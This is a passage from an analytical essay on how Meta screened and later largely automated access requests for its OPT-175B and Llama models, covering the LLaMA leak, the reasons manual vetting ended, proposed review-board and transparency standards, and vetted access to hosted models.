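The second request seems to have served only to link Meta's approval to a Hugging Face account, but it gave applicants two new ways to fail. Many people found the model on Hugging Face first and requested access there before visiting Meta's website. Others used a university email address with Meta and a personal one with Hugging Face.

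Neither mistake was easy to correct. In September 2023, a user who had applied in the wrong order wrote that their request stayed unapproved after Meta's email arrived, and that there was no button to resubmit it. Another user, whose two email addresses had not matched, added the academic one to their Hugging Face account and then asked on GitHub for somebody to approve the request.

### How quickly Meta's own email arrived

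The first GitHub user to report having a Llama 2 link posted at 16:31 UTC (9:31 a.m. in California) on launch day. At least a dozen others had one by the end of the day. After the LLaMA announcement, the first clear report of a link came on the sixth day.

On 30 October 2023, a PhD student wrote that students in their department had received Meta's emails "within seconds" until about three days earlier, when the emails stopped coming. Other applicants wrote that theirs arrived immediately.

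Some applicants received nothing, including one who had applied on the day of the release and again later. On 25 July they still had no link, although they could see "plenty of seemingly automatic approvals" for others. In August another applicant had waited more than ten days and tried a second email address. Two more had waited about two weeks in September and October, and none of the four reported a refusal.

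Technical faults probably explain part of this. On the day the PhD student complained, another user reported that clicking "Accept and Continue" did nothing in three browsers and on a phone. Other people had used the wrong form. In late November, a user who had requested access several times realised they had been filling in a Google form, presumably the old one for LLaMA, which had never been the way to get Llama 2.

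Researchers who needed the original LLaMA still had trouble with the old form. On 8 November a PhD student wrote that they and others in their department had filled it in and never heard back. They needed the LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters to replicate a paper's results, and Meta had not released a Llama 2 model of that size. The same person may have written the complaint of 30 October, which has similar wording. If so, students who usually got Llama 2 within seconds could not get LLaMA with the same university addresses.

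### How long people waited on Hugging Face

Hugging Face requests took longer and failed for less clear reasons. In *[READ IF YOU DO NOT HAVE ACCESS] Getting access to the model*, the user osanseviero told people to fill in Meta's form using the same email address as on Hugging Face, then submit the second request and wait one to two hours. These instructions were for Llama Guard, a Meta model that checks text for unsafe content, but the procedure was the same for Llama 2. The wait was much shorter than the one to two days Meta had promised for Llama 2.

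One person who replied had been waiting for a few days. After osanseviero asked whether they had followed the steps in order and used the same address throughout, the person reported receiving an email granting access. Several others wrote that they had followed the steps and were still waiting, or that Meta had approved them but Hugging Face had not.

From late August to mid-December 2023, at least eight people posted on the Llama GitHub page that their Hugging Face requests were still pending, even though Meta had approved them or they had filled in both forms. Four suspected that they had applied in the wrong order or used different email addresses. The other four believed their addresses matched, and one of them had waited ten days and then applied again from another account, but that request also stayed pending.

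Complaints on Hugging Face's forum were similar. One applicant had made the requests in the wrong order and waited more than a week. A second had made them in the right order and was still waiting after ten days, and a third had waited more than a month. A fourth had tried three email addresses, and Meta accepted all three almost immediately, but the requests on Hugging Face were all still pending.

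Following the instructions helped some people, but the mistakes Meta warned about explain only some of the delays. As with the posts about LLaMA, the complaints don't show how common delays were.

### Whether anyone read the requests

Meta does not seem to have announced that it had automated its approvals, so the evidence is indirect. The strongest evidence is the speed of the replies, because a member of staff could not open a request, consider the applicant and reply within seconds, let alone do so for everyone who applied.

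The link that somebody posted on GitHub on 30 July also suggests that approval was automated. If the link lasted the usual 24 hours, Meta sent it at 07:43 UTC, nine minutes before it was posted. That was 00:43 on a Sunday in California. Meta has offices in other time zones, but a script is much more likely than a reviewer to have approved the request.

An automatic decision could still involve checks, such as rejecting requests from sanctioned countries or comparing names with a list. A program cannot easily judge whether someone's research is worthwhile, but Meta had already stopped asking about research.

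Users disagreed about who decided on the Hugging Face requests. People in osanseviero's thread asked osanseviero to approve their requests. In November 2023 a GitHub user tagged somebody in a request for access because they had seen that person "approving most requests", which suggests that staff sometimes intervened. But a commenter in *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a later thread on Hugging Face's forum, thought that Hugging Face did not intervene and that approval was between the publisher and the user.

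The reports fit a mixture of automatic and manual approval fairly well. If a program checked each new request once against Meta's list of approved email addresses, it would let most people in within an hour or two. A request made too early, or from a different address, would not match and would stay pending until a person dealt with it. This would explain why the order of the two forms mattered so much and why some people got access only after asking for help. It doesn't explain why some applicants who did everything correctly still waited, so there must have been other faults or checks.

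Approval through Meta's own form was nearly automatic, but the Hugging Face request probably needed human attention more often, if only to finish what the program had left undone.

### Refusals without reasons

Applicants for the first LLaMA had mostly complained of getting no reply, but some Llama 2 applicants received refusals. On 8 December 2023 a GitHub user wrote that they had applied several times, with different email addresses and organisations, and each time received two copies of an email beginning "Sorry, you are not eligible to access Llama 2". They asked whether Meta had stopped accepting applications or whether this was a bug.

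The refusal was better than no answer because the user could stop waiting, but it came without a reason, so they could only change the details one at a time and try again. Since a new address and organisation made no difference, the cause was probably something they had kept the same, such as their name or country.

Other people were approved on one site and refused on the other. In *Approved by Llama, denied by HF for Llama2-HF*, an engineer working alone on offline AI programs described receiving download links and a licence from Meta. Hugging Face then displayed a message that the publisher, Meta, had rejected the request. The engineer asked whether this was a separate programme, and the only reply was "Yes." Using different email addresses on the two sites might have caused the conflict, though most people who made that mistake reported that their requests stayed pending.

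Being independent did not in itself disqualify an applicant, since Meta had approved this engineer on its own website. The same goes for hugepofs, the self-taught programmer in Arkansas whom Meta refused on Hugging Face. Meta's licence does not require a university or company affiliation, and many hobbyists had the model. Still, an independent applicant who is refused without a reason is left wondering whether affiliation was the problem, especially since it had counted in applications for OPT-175B and probably for LLaMA.

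### Llama 3

Requests for Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, could take longer than those for Llama 2. In *Waiting for llama3 access for more than 48 hours*, onkarbhardwaj reported that a Llama 2 request had gone through quickly but a Llama 3 request was still pending after two days. One person replied that they had been waiting for more than five days, and another for over a month. Long waits therefore still occurred nine months after the procedure began, though three reports are far too few to show that Meta had become slower in general.

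The best-documented refusal from this period involved a self-taught student in France, who started the thread on systematic rejections. The student was taking paid online courses whose exercises required Llama models. Meta rejected requests for every version of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 that the student tried. The student mentions that Llama 4 was unavailable in the European Union, which dates the thread to April 2025 or later.

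One of these rejections arrived in under 30 seconds. The student concluded that it was "clearly not a human review", which seems right. The student asked what the criteria were, whether applicants needed an institutional affiliation and how to appeal, but nobody in the thread could answer. The student also pointed to the discussion page for one of the Llama 3.1 models, where others were complaining of unexplained rejections.

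Under manual screening, a reviewer might have wrongly refused an applicant, but a better application might have changed the outcome. The student in France could not improve the application, because the form had no field for describing the research or the course. An automatic procedure is much easier for most applicants, but it can be worse for the few it rejects by mistake if nobody looks at their cases.

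### The forms in 2026

Meta still has a form on its own website, *Request Access to Llama Models*, where applicants enter their name, date of birth, email address, country or region, organisation and job title. These fields do not include publications or the intended use of the model.

Meta tells applicants to give their legal name and the full name of their organisation "with all corporate identifiers", which presumably means endings such as Ltd or GmbH. It also tells them to avoid acronyms and special characters. Applicants who ignore these instructions may not get any models.

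Meta doesn't explain why its instructions require this much precision, but the most plausible purpose is to screen applicants against government lists of sanctioned people and restricted organisations. A program comparing names with a list would need exact names, while a reviewer assessing a researcher would recognise an abbreviation such as MIT. A date of birth helps to distinguish two people with the same name and lets Meta check that applicants are old enough to accept the licence.

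If this is the form's purpose, it could explain some of the refusals. An applicant who shares a name with someone on a sanctions list might fail within seconds, and would fail again with a new email address and employer. An abbreviated organisation name or a mistyped date of birth might also lead to a refusal. This is a guess about the individual cases, since none of the refused applicants learned the reason.

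Meta's request page may have caused some applicants to enter the wrong birthday. In December 2023 a GitHub user noticed that the page's date menu gave each month the number of days in the previous month, so February had 31 days and March had 28. The menu was probably for the date of birth, in which case an applicant born on 31 March could not enter their real birthday.

Meta seems to have merged the two requests for people who use Hugging Face. On its help page *Hugging Face*, Meta tells them to choose a model on the site, fill in their information there and accept the licence. It no longer mentions visiting Meta's website first or using the same email address for both requests. The notice on the Llama 2 page likewise asks people to share their contact information with Meta directly. Merging the requests removes the two mistakes that left so many requests pending in 2023.

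Meta now tells Hugging Face applicants that its review could take up to a few days, longer than the one to two days it promised for Llama 2. It does not say whether a person or a program does the review.

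## Why Meta stopped vetting researchers by hand

Meta never publicly explained why it stopped screening applicants. When it announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, it gave reasons for opening the model to everyone but did not mention its reviewers, the queue or the conditions it had set. There are four plausible explanations: too many people applied, the leak of LLaMA's weights made screening pointless, Meta wanted businesses to use its models, and people could get comparable models without filling in a form. The business explanation fits the evidence best, although the leak seems to have pushed Meta towards seeking business users.

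Most of that evidence comes from announcements, interviews and press reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources. In the best-known court case about Llama, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta over its use of copyrighted books to train the models. The case does not seem to have produced a public document that explains the change in release policy.

### Why Meta had screened applicants for LLaMA

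When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, it said it had chosen a non-commercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote more bluntly on X that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). He had posted this by 12 April, when a GitHub user quoted another part of the remark.

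LeCun was referring to Galactica, a model that Meta trained on scientific texts and released in November 2022. It cited nonexistent research papers on topics such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut down the public demo after three days of criticism.

Galactica may help explain why Meta required an application form even for the smallest LLaMA model. It can't explain why Meta began screening researchers, because Meta had introduced the OPT-175B form six months before Galactica came out.

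People familiar with the discussions told The New York Times (2023) that Meta's legal and policy teams also objected when LeCun's researchers in Paris asked to release the model as open source. According to the newspaper's sources, Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg that an open release could attract regulators who were already pursuing the company.

The form was probably a compromise that let the researchers share their model and let the lawyers show a list of approved recipients. Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview in June 2023 that Meta had put off deciding on commercial release for the first version.

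Meta dropped the screening despite continuing objections inside the company. Goldman reports that some executives still worried that summer about the legal consequences if somebody used Llama 2 for hacking.

### More than 100,000 requests

In its Llama 2 announcement, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) attributed the number to Meta, and there seems to be no independent count. Meta did not say what it counted as a request. Some people applied more than once, so there were probably fewer applicants than requests.

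The two announcements were 144 days apart, so requests averaged about 694 a day, 13 times the rate for OPT-175B. Meta had given about 8 entities a day access to OPT-175B. At that pace, it would have needed about 34 years to approve 100,000 requests.

That figure shows how poorly the 2022 procedure would have worked, but it doesn't measure what Meta could have done, because Meta would not have approved every request and may have chosen the slow pace for OPT-175B.

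Some evidence suggests that Meta worked faster on LLaMA. The New York Times reports that Meta released the model to 4,000 researchers outside the company. If this was the total for the 144 days, Meta approved about 28 people a day. The newspaper does not make clear whether the 4,000 were the total or only an initial group, so dividing 4,000 by 100,000 does not give an acceptance rate.

The number of people Meta would have needed to read the forms is a better test of capacity. The table again assumes ten minutes per form, and it also assumes a 40-hour week.

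| Model | Requests reported by Meta | Period | Requests per day | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 4,500 | 84 days | 54 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA | 100,000 | 144 days | 694 | 20 |
| Llama 2 | 150,000 | First week | 21,400 | 625 |

A research team could not have spared twenty reviewers, but Meta, with annual revenue of about $135 billion, could have hired them. The volume of requests therefore explains the long waits and unanswered forms quite well, though it does not show that Meta had to give up screening.

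Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests for Llama 2 in the first week. Some people made several requests because links expired after a day, but reading them all would still have taken hundreds of reviewers, more than Meta was going to hire. These requests came after Meta had opened the model to businesses and hobbyists, so they cannot have caused the decision to stop manual screening, though Meta may have expected something like them. They do show why Meta could not easily have gone back to it.

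The number of applications explains why Meta would automate its checks, but not why it stopped asking about publications and research plans. Meta could have kept the same criteria and written a program to approve anyone with an email address at a known university and pass all other applications to a human reviewer.

Meta wrote in the Llama 2 announcement that it had been "blown away by the huge demand", and cited the 100,000 requests as evidence that people wanted the model. It never gave the work of reviewing applications as a reason for ending manual vetting.

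### The leak

On 3 March 2023, a week after the LLaMA announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A machine learning engineer who had both copies told The Verge that the leaked files matched Meta's.

The weights may have leaked even earlier. At 23:05 UTC on 2 March, about a day after the first approvals, a GitHub user proposed that Meta save bandwidth by distributing the model through file sharing, and apparently included a link to the leaked copy.

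After the leak, Meta's screening could keep the model only from people who chose to respect a refusal. Two GitHub users made this point at the time. On 3 March, one argued in issue 94 that it no longer made sense for Meta to "gatekeep" the weights, because the restriction encouraged people to download the leaked copy without signing anything. The user expected that more "bad guys" than "good guys" would soon have the model.

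Issue 266, posted in April, was about careful researchers stuck in a "gray zone" while others used the leaked copy. Its writer said that the research licence allowed scientific use, and that LeCun's reason for restricting the model no longer applied once anyone could get it. The writer also asked Meta for its position.

*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example of the same problem. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, creating Alpaca, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Meanwhile, others were putting copies of LLaMA itself on public websites.

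In principle, Meta could still have screened applicants for Llama 2 after the first LLaMA leaked, since nobody had leaked the new model. But one careless recipient is enough to leak a model, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose Meta gives a model to 4,000 people, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^4,000, or about 98%. To keep the overall risk below 10%, each recipient's chance would have to be below about one in 38,000, and reviewers reading short forms cannot judge strangers that precisely.

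Zuckerberg said in the June interview that the model had "left the building" because Meta had shared it with so many researchers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

Meta was still approving applicants in late June, months after the leak. Joelle Pineau, who ran its AI research, acknowledged after the leak that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights on 6 March, and later that month had GitHub take down a program that downloaded them. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported on 8 March that Meta would continue its open research practices, which then included the form.

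The leak probably influenced Meta's decision indirectly. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders and led them to consider an open release of the next one. The leak alone does not seem to have persuaded Meta that screening was useless, since the company did not drop the LLaMA form in March and kept it even after releasing Llama 2 without a research review.

### The case for stricter vetting

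Others thought the leak showed that Meta should have been more careful. On 6 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published their letter to Zuckerberg with a press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, which described the company's vetting and safeguards as apparently "minimal". The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish had predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing, and had called releasing such models "a terrible idea".

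In the letter, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law complained that Meta should have known the weights would spread and did not seem to have assessed what would happen if they did. They accepted that researchers can do things with a full model that they cannot easily do with a closed one, and that concentrating AI in a few firms could stifle competition. For the time being, though, they preferred models that a company can still correct after release.

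They gave the example of asking for a note that pretends to be from someone's son who needs money. ChatGPT refused to write it and LLaMA complied. This was a fair criticism of releasing a model with no safety training, but better vetting would have changed who could make the request without changing the model's response.

The senators' judgement of the vetting was also an inference from the leak, since they asked Meta in the same letter what criteria it had used. *Runaway LLaMA* provides further evidence for their view in its description of a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Its creator, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, said it ran on a legitimate download. If Ortega got the weights through the form, Meta's reviewers either did not ask enough about the project or could not have predicted it.

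Meta could have made a leak less likely by approving far fewer people, requiring them to log in to download the files, or putting a hidden mark in each recipient's copy. Issue 94 raised the possibility that Meta had marked the copies to identify the leaker. Marked copies might have deterred a careless academic, though someone who altered the weights might also have removed the mark.

These measures would have worked best for a small group of trusted laboratories, and they would have made the complaints from independent researchers much worse. The alternatives in the senators' letter, an API or a restricted environment at Meta, would have prevented recipients from leaking the files by never giving them copies, but would have made some research harder or impossible.

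Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, was also worried about the leak, telling The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release damages trust between companies and academics and makes it harder for people to release things. In March 2023 it would have been reasonable to expect Meta to be more cautious with its next release, as Biderman feared.

The senators also asked Meta whether the leak had changed its policies and whether it had rules for deciding when a model was too capable to release. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Meta nonetheless released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter.

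Whether the restrictions were worth tightening depends partly on how much harm the leak did, and there was little evidence of harm in the first weeks. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had found no documented cases of the predicted malicious use of language models. Goldman cites a more serious case, a Reuters report of November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Meta's licences prohibited this, but a stricter application form would probably not have stopped an army that could find a copy elsewhere.

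### Models that needed no form

The University of Washington team had opened its Grover-Mega model in 2019 because other groups had released similar ones. Meta made a similar argument in July 2023, noting that developers had already released "dozens of large language models". By then, BLOOM had been available without an application for a year, and Together AI had started in April 2023 to reproduce LLaMA's training data so that others could build an open equivalent.

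Some users thought equivalent open models already existed. On 14 April, one of them asked Zuckerberg on GitHub to put the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model under Apache, a permissive open-source licence. The user argued that releasing it would do no harm because open models of about the same size already matched it, but gave no test results.

Zuckerberg preferred to compare Llama with larger models that nobody could download. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* summarises his position in June: current systems were still limited, Meta's were much smaller than those of OpenAI and Google, and the company would have to reconsider if AI approached superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument that Llama was not the most dangerous model, but the relevant comparison for screening is with other downloadable models. OpenAI's model was not a full substitute for weights on a spammer's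 own machine, because OpenAI could close the spammer's account.

On that comparison, Meta's case was weaker than it sounded. If dozens of equally good models had been freely available, people would have had much less reason to make 150,000 requests for Llama 2 in a week. Meta also promoted Llama 2 as a tool that most businesses would struggle to build themselves. The alternatives made a form hard to justify for a small model, but they did not make the 70-billion-parameter version redundant.

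Competition also mattered because Meta was behind its rivals and outsiders could help it catch up. In *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter*, Schneier and Waldo (2023) described how programmers started modifying LLaMA immediately after the leak and soon made models small enough to train and run on a laptop. Zuckerberg said in the June interview that volunteers had written a more efficient version of the software for running LLaMA, and that Meta now needed much less computing power to use the model itself.

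Meta had restricted LLaMA to researchers, then found that some of the most useful work came from people who just wanted to run the model. Many of them would not have passed the old review, since an engineer can write fast code at home without a publication list or a university address.

### What businesses needed

Companies had been asking to use LLaMA since the spring. On 20 March a GitHub user asked whether they could use the model at their company or only for research, and on 29 March another asked about selling a fine-tuned version. LeCun told Goldman that people also wrote directly to him, Zuckerberg and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open the model. Meta's leaders discussed the next release in weekly calls.

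After the leak, a law firm could get a copy of the weights but had no right to build a service on them. Zuckerberg said in June that reputable companies had generally respected the ban on commercial use. As a result, people who ignored Meta's terms had the model while the companies most likely to build products on it stayed away, and Meta could change that only by issuing a new licence.

Supporters of an open release, including LeCun and Pineau, argued that it would improve the model faster and more cheaply. Opponents asked how Meta would ever charge for something customers were used to getting free. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg consulted people on every side. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then said "Okay, we're just going to do it" and approved the open release.

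These recollections come mostly from people who had wanted the release and who spoke to Goldman more than a year later, when Llama was a success. They may have overstated the role of public demand in the decision. But The New York Times, which relied on other sources, also describes an argument over speed, legal risk and Meta's position against OpenAI. Neither Goldman nor the Times mentions a problem with the researcher application form.

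A commercial licence removes the main reason to check whether applicants are researchers. If a bank may use the model to answer customers' questions, there is little point in asking its engineer for a list of papers. The licence explains why Meta dropped the criteria instead of automating the checks, a choice that neither the volume of requests nor the leak explains on its own.

Meta's distribution plans also made manual screening difficult. On the day of the release, Meta offered Llama 2 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and also through Amazon's cloud and Hugging Face. Developers expect to start using a cloud product immediately and would not have waited a month for Meta's researchers to approve them.

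Meta could have stopped asking for research credentials and still checked applicants for signs of danger, but it put most of its precautions into the model and the licence. Meta employees and outside testers tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta used the results to train the chat versions further. A use policy prohibited certain applications. Meta argued in the announcement that openness was safer because many more people would find faults and help fix them. That argument applies equally to the first LLaMA, so it does not explain why Meta changed its mind in five months. The additional safety work is a better explanation, although Meta also released versions of Llama 2 without the chat training.

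The licence still required the largest technology companies to ask for separate permission. Goldman sees this rule mainly as a way to deter Meta's competitors, and so does Robison (2023) in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*.

Patrick Wendell of the software company Databricks thought Zuckerberg gave the model away to prevent one or two companies from controlling access to AI. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that an open release did not hurt Meta's revenue the way it would hurt a company that sells access to its models. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, was less sure of Meta's motives and called them "the big puzzle".

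Meta's later plans also suggest that the policy depended on its business interests. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that the company was turning to a model that customers would pay to use, and might keep its weights private. Two months before Llama 2 came out, Pineau had told MIT Technology Review (2023) that openness was "the right thing to do right now", but that she did not know whether Meta would keep the same strategy for the next five years.

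## Proposed standards for deciding who gets access

Two weeks after Meta announced OPT-175B, four Stanford researchers proposed that a review board judge requests for access to large models. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, later led the first edition of an index that scored developers partly on whether applicants could find out how to apply and how applications would be judged. None of Meta's three procedures fully meets either standard. The same gaps have reappeared since 2025 in how AI companies vet people who want to use their most capable models over the internet.

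### The review board

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (17 May 2022), Liang, Bommasani, Creel and Reich objected that every developer was setting its release policy alone. Microsoft, for example, offered an API only to selected academics, while Google had published only papers about its largest models. They thought acting alone was risky, because a single developer could release something dangerous, and wasteful, because each company had to discover the same harms for itself.

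They proposed the following procedure:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits two or three pages on the project's goals, the type of access it needs and how they would manage ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review the proposal and can put questions to the researcher.
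4. The board's chairs recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it.
5. The developer makes the final decision.

Reviewers would consider the project's scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement, and might give priority to work on safety and bias. The standards don't mention affiliation or publications, but early results from smaller models would help an applicant. The hypothetical engineer in Nairobi, with her detailed plan, would probably have ranked above the professor who wrote two sentences.

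The board could also match the level of access to the project's needs. Some researchers need only an API, and others could work with the weights on the developer's own machines. Meta's form for OPT-175B offered only a full copy of the weights.

Liang and colleagues wanted a board with members from universities, industry and civil society. They thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without developers might achieve little. They left open whether proposals, reviews and names should be public, but recommended openness unless there was a good reason for secrecy.

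The proposed board seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, and there is no sign that Meta adopted it. Meta's researchers probably knew about the idea, since Liang and colleagues thank Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, for feedback.

The board could only advise, which was an obvious weakness. A developer that ignored the advice would have to do so publicly, so the scheme relied on companies caring what other researchers thought of them. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* discusses Reich's wider case for professional norms in AI and calls such self-government a reasonable start, though no guarantee against bad actors. Its example of a bad actor is He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies. He lost his job and a court sentenced him to prison, but the board would have had no comparable power behind it.

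The board's workload would also have been very heavy. With three reviewers each, the 4,500 requests for OPT-175B would have required 13,500 reviews. At a guessed half hour per review, that is 6,750 hours, or 14 people working full-time for twelve weeks. At the same rate, the 100,000 requests for LLaMA would have needed about 180 people working full-time from the LLaMA announcement to the Llama 2 announcement. The real numbers would have been lower, because having to write a proposal would have put off many casual applicants. Still, the board was much better suited to reviewing a few hundred serious projects than to handling requests for a download that hobbyists and companies also wanted.

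### The transparency index's test

The test in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is less demanding. The index gives developers a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, and one of these is a protocol for giving outsiders access to the model. To get the point, a developer has to disclose the protocol's key details, including:

- where people can request access;
- explicit criteria for selecting them;
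- a transparent decision on access within a specified, reasonable period.

This test measures disclosure and has little to do with the quality of the criteria. A developer that accepted only professors from ten named universities, and answered them within 30 days, could pass. The requirement is still useful because applicants who know the criteria and the deadline can decide whether to apply and can tell when a reply is overdue. It would also cost a developer far less than a review board.

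In the May 2024 edition, Llama 2 got the point even though Meta had not disclosed its response time. The scorers do not seem to have relaxed the rules, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) describes the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding each. However, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), developers now reported the information used for scoring themselves, whereas the first team had searched for what was already public.

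The score is defensible if the three items are examples of key details and a developer can miss one. It also makes practical sense for most applicants, because a deadline protects people from waiting indefinitely, and most people who filled in Meta's form for Llama 2 barely waited.

The score looks too generous given the minority of applicants whose requests got stuck. They needed a stated decision time more than other applicants did, because they could not tell a slow decision from a fault. Meta's unexplained refusals also suggest that it was applying an undisclosed criterion. A strict scorer could have withheld the point for either reason.

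*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the list of indicators and dropped the one on access protocols. Developers can now get one point each for disclosing how they grant outsiders free API credits, disclosing whether they offer anyone specialised access, and releasing the weights openly. Judging by the short definitions, a company could get the point for specialised access without publishing any criteria or deadline. The timing was unfortunate, because vetted access to the most capable models became much more common in 2026.

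### How Meta's procedures compare

The table applies the 2023 test to all three procedures. The ratings are the author's own assessment, not scores from the index.

| Part of the test | OPT-175B | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place to apply | Met | Met | Met, though the Hugging Face copy needed a second request |
| Explicit selection criteria | Partly met: eligible groups at launch, conditions for priority twelve weeks later | Mostly not met: eligible groups only, then a "case-by-case" decision | Mostly met: accept the licence and give accurate details, but some refusals had no stated reason |
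| A clear decision within a stated time | Not met | Not met | Not met for Meta's own form, though most answers came quickly; stated but not always kept on Hugging Face |

All three fail on a strict reading. LLaMA does worst, which is odd because Meta had published its conditions for OPT-175B seven months earlier and could have repeated or amended them in a paragraph.

Setting a deadline would have been almost as easy. Employers with too many applications to answer often tell applicants to assume they were unsuccessful if they hear nothing within, say, six weeks. This is worse than a reply, but the LLaMA applicant who seems to have posted in both April and June would at least have known when to stop waiting.

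The order is different under the review board standard. OPT-175B comes closest to meeting it because Meta gave priority to applicants with a detailed research plan, although it did not ask outsiders to help judge them. Llama 2 has the clearest rules of the three but no review of the research. Whether the lack of review is a fault depends on how useful the reviewing was.

### For and against vetting

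Supporters of vetting worry about careless people as well as malicious ones. Liang and colleagues warned that even a release aimed at researchers could let somebody deploy a model without the necessary safeguards and cause harm, "intentionally or not". An application can catch some of these cases. For example, a reviewer may notice that a project would expose patients to an untested model, or the applicant may notice this earlier, when writing about risks. Meta's published conditions for OPT-175B did not include a plan for handling risks, so Meta got less of this benefit than it could have.

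Vetting also allows a developer to widen access in stages. Liang and colleagues described three rings of users: the developer's trusted colleagues, people it approves after a public call, and the general public. They wanted the developer to set conditions for moving from one ring to the next, such as enough time for researchers to analyse the model and a safety standard for it to meet. AI Sweden's trial of GPT-SW3 roughly followed this pattern. Meta set no such conditions for OPT-175B, and the leak opened LLaMA directly to the general public.

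In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) rejected the case for withholding weights. Their team at EleutherAI released its 20-billion-parameter model to everyone. They noted that organisations calling large models too dangerous to release were not proposing to stop using them. They argued that companies and governments rich enough to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual, so giving only those organisations access would not prevent harm.

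They also thought openness would prevent some harm by letting more people study the models' faults. As evidence, they cited seven works, made possible by earlier public releases, on the limits and ethics of language models. One is a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist about a way to read a model's intermediate predictions from its inner layers. Someone publishing under a pseudonym on a web forum would have had trouble meeting Meta's conditions for OPT-175B, so screening by affiliation can miss work like this.

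The comparison between companies and individuals is less convincing. A government has its model whether or not a spammer has one, so the spammer's damage adds to the total, even if a government can do more. Black and colleagues would need to show that this extra harm is small or that the benefits exceed it. Their argument also fits a model that only its owner can use, such as DeepMind's Gopher, better than it fits OPT-175B, which Meta offered to universities and charities too.

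Black and colleagues addressed the extra harm their release might cause, though mainly the risk of speeding up the development of more powerful AI. They argued that the organisations pushing hardest in that direction already had stronger models, so the release would mostly help people with less money. They conceded that this depended on the circumstances of their release, and urged anyone releasing a powerful model to think carefully about what to release and when. The argument therefore supports releasing a model that is behind the best ones much more than it supports releasing one that is ahead of them.

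Connor Leahy, a co-author of *GPT-NeoX-20B*, now works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In April 2026 he compared access to powerful models with pollution in drinking water, according to Vesti.bg's retelling of a TIME article. Governments set the limits on pollution, and Leahy did not think AI companies should set their own limits.

### Vetting people who use hosted models

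Since 2025 the argument has moved to hosted models, which people use without downloading the weights. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers have, sets out a procedure much like the one Liang and colleagues wanted. A defender applies, giving more detail for higher levels of access, and somebody checks their identity and background before deciding. An independent body that accredits security experts could make the decision instead of the developer. For riskier models, approved users might have to work at secured terminals in a controlled building.

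OpenAI still decides who gets access but wants to automate the decision. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced that it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Those who also show that they are professional defenders can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

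OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. This resembles Meta's move from reading research plans to near-automatic approval, except that Meta mostly stopped assessing who deserved the model, while OpenAI still does and would like to automate the assessment.

OpenAI's procedure for the life sciences, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is more demanding and is open only to organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about controls on insiders, which Meta's published conditions left out, including a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

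By the 2023 test, this form does well on where to apply and fairly well on criteria, but OpenAI does not say when applicants will get a decision. An independent biologist cannot qualify, just as an independent researcher did not fit the categories for OPT-175B. OpenAI makes users cover certain legal costs, as Meta did with LLaMA, but only OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this.

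### What changes when a developer can withdraw access

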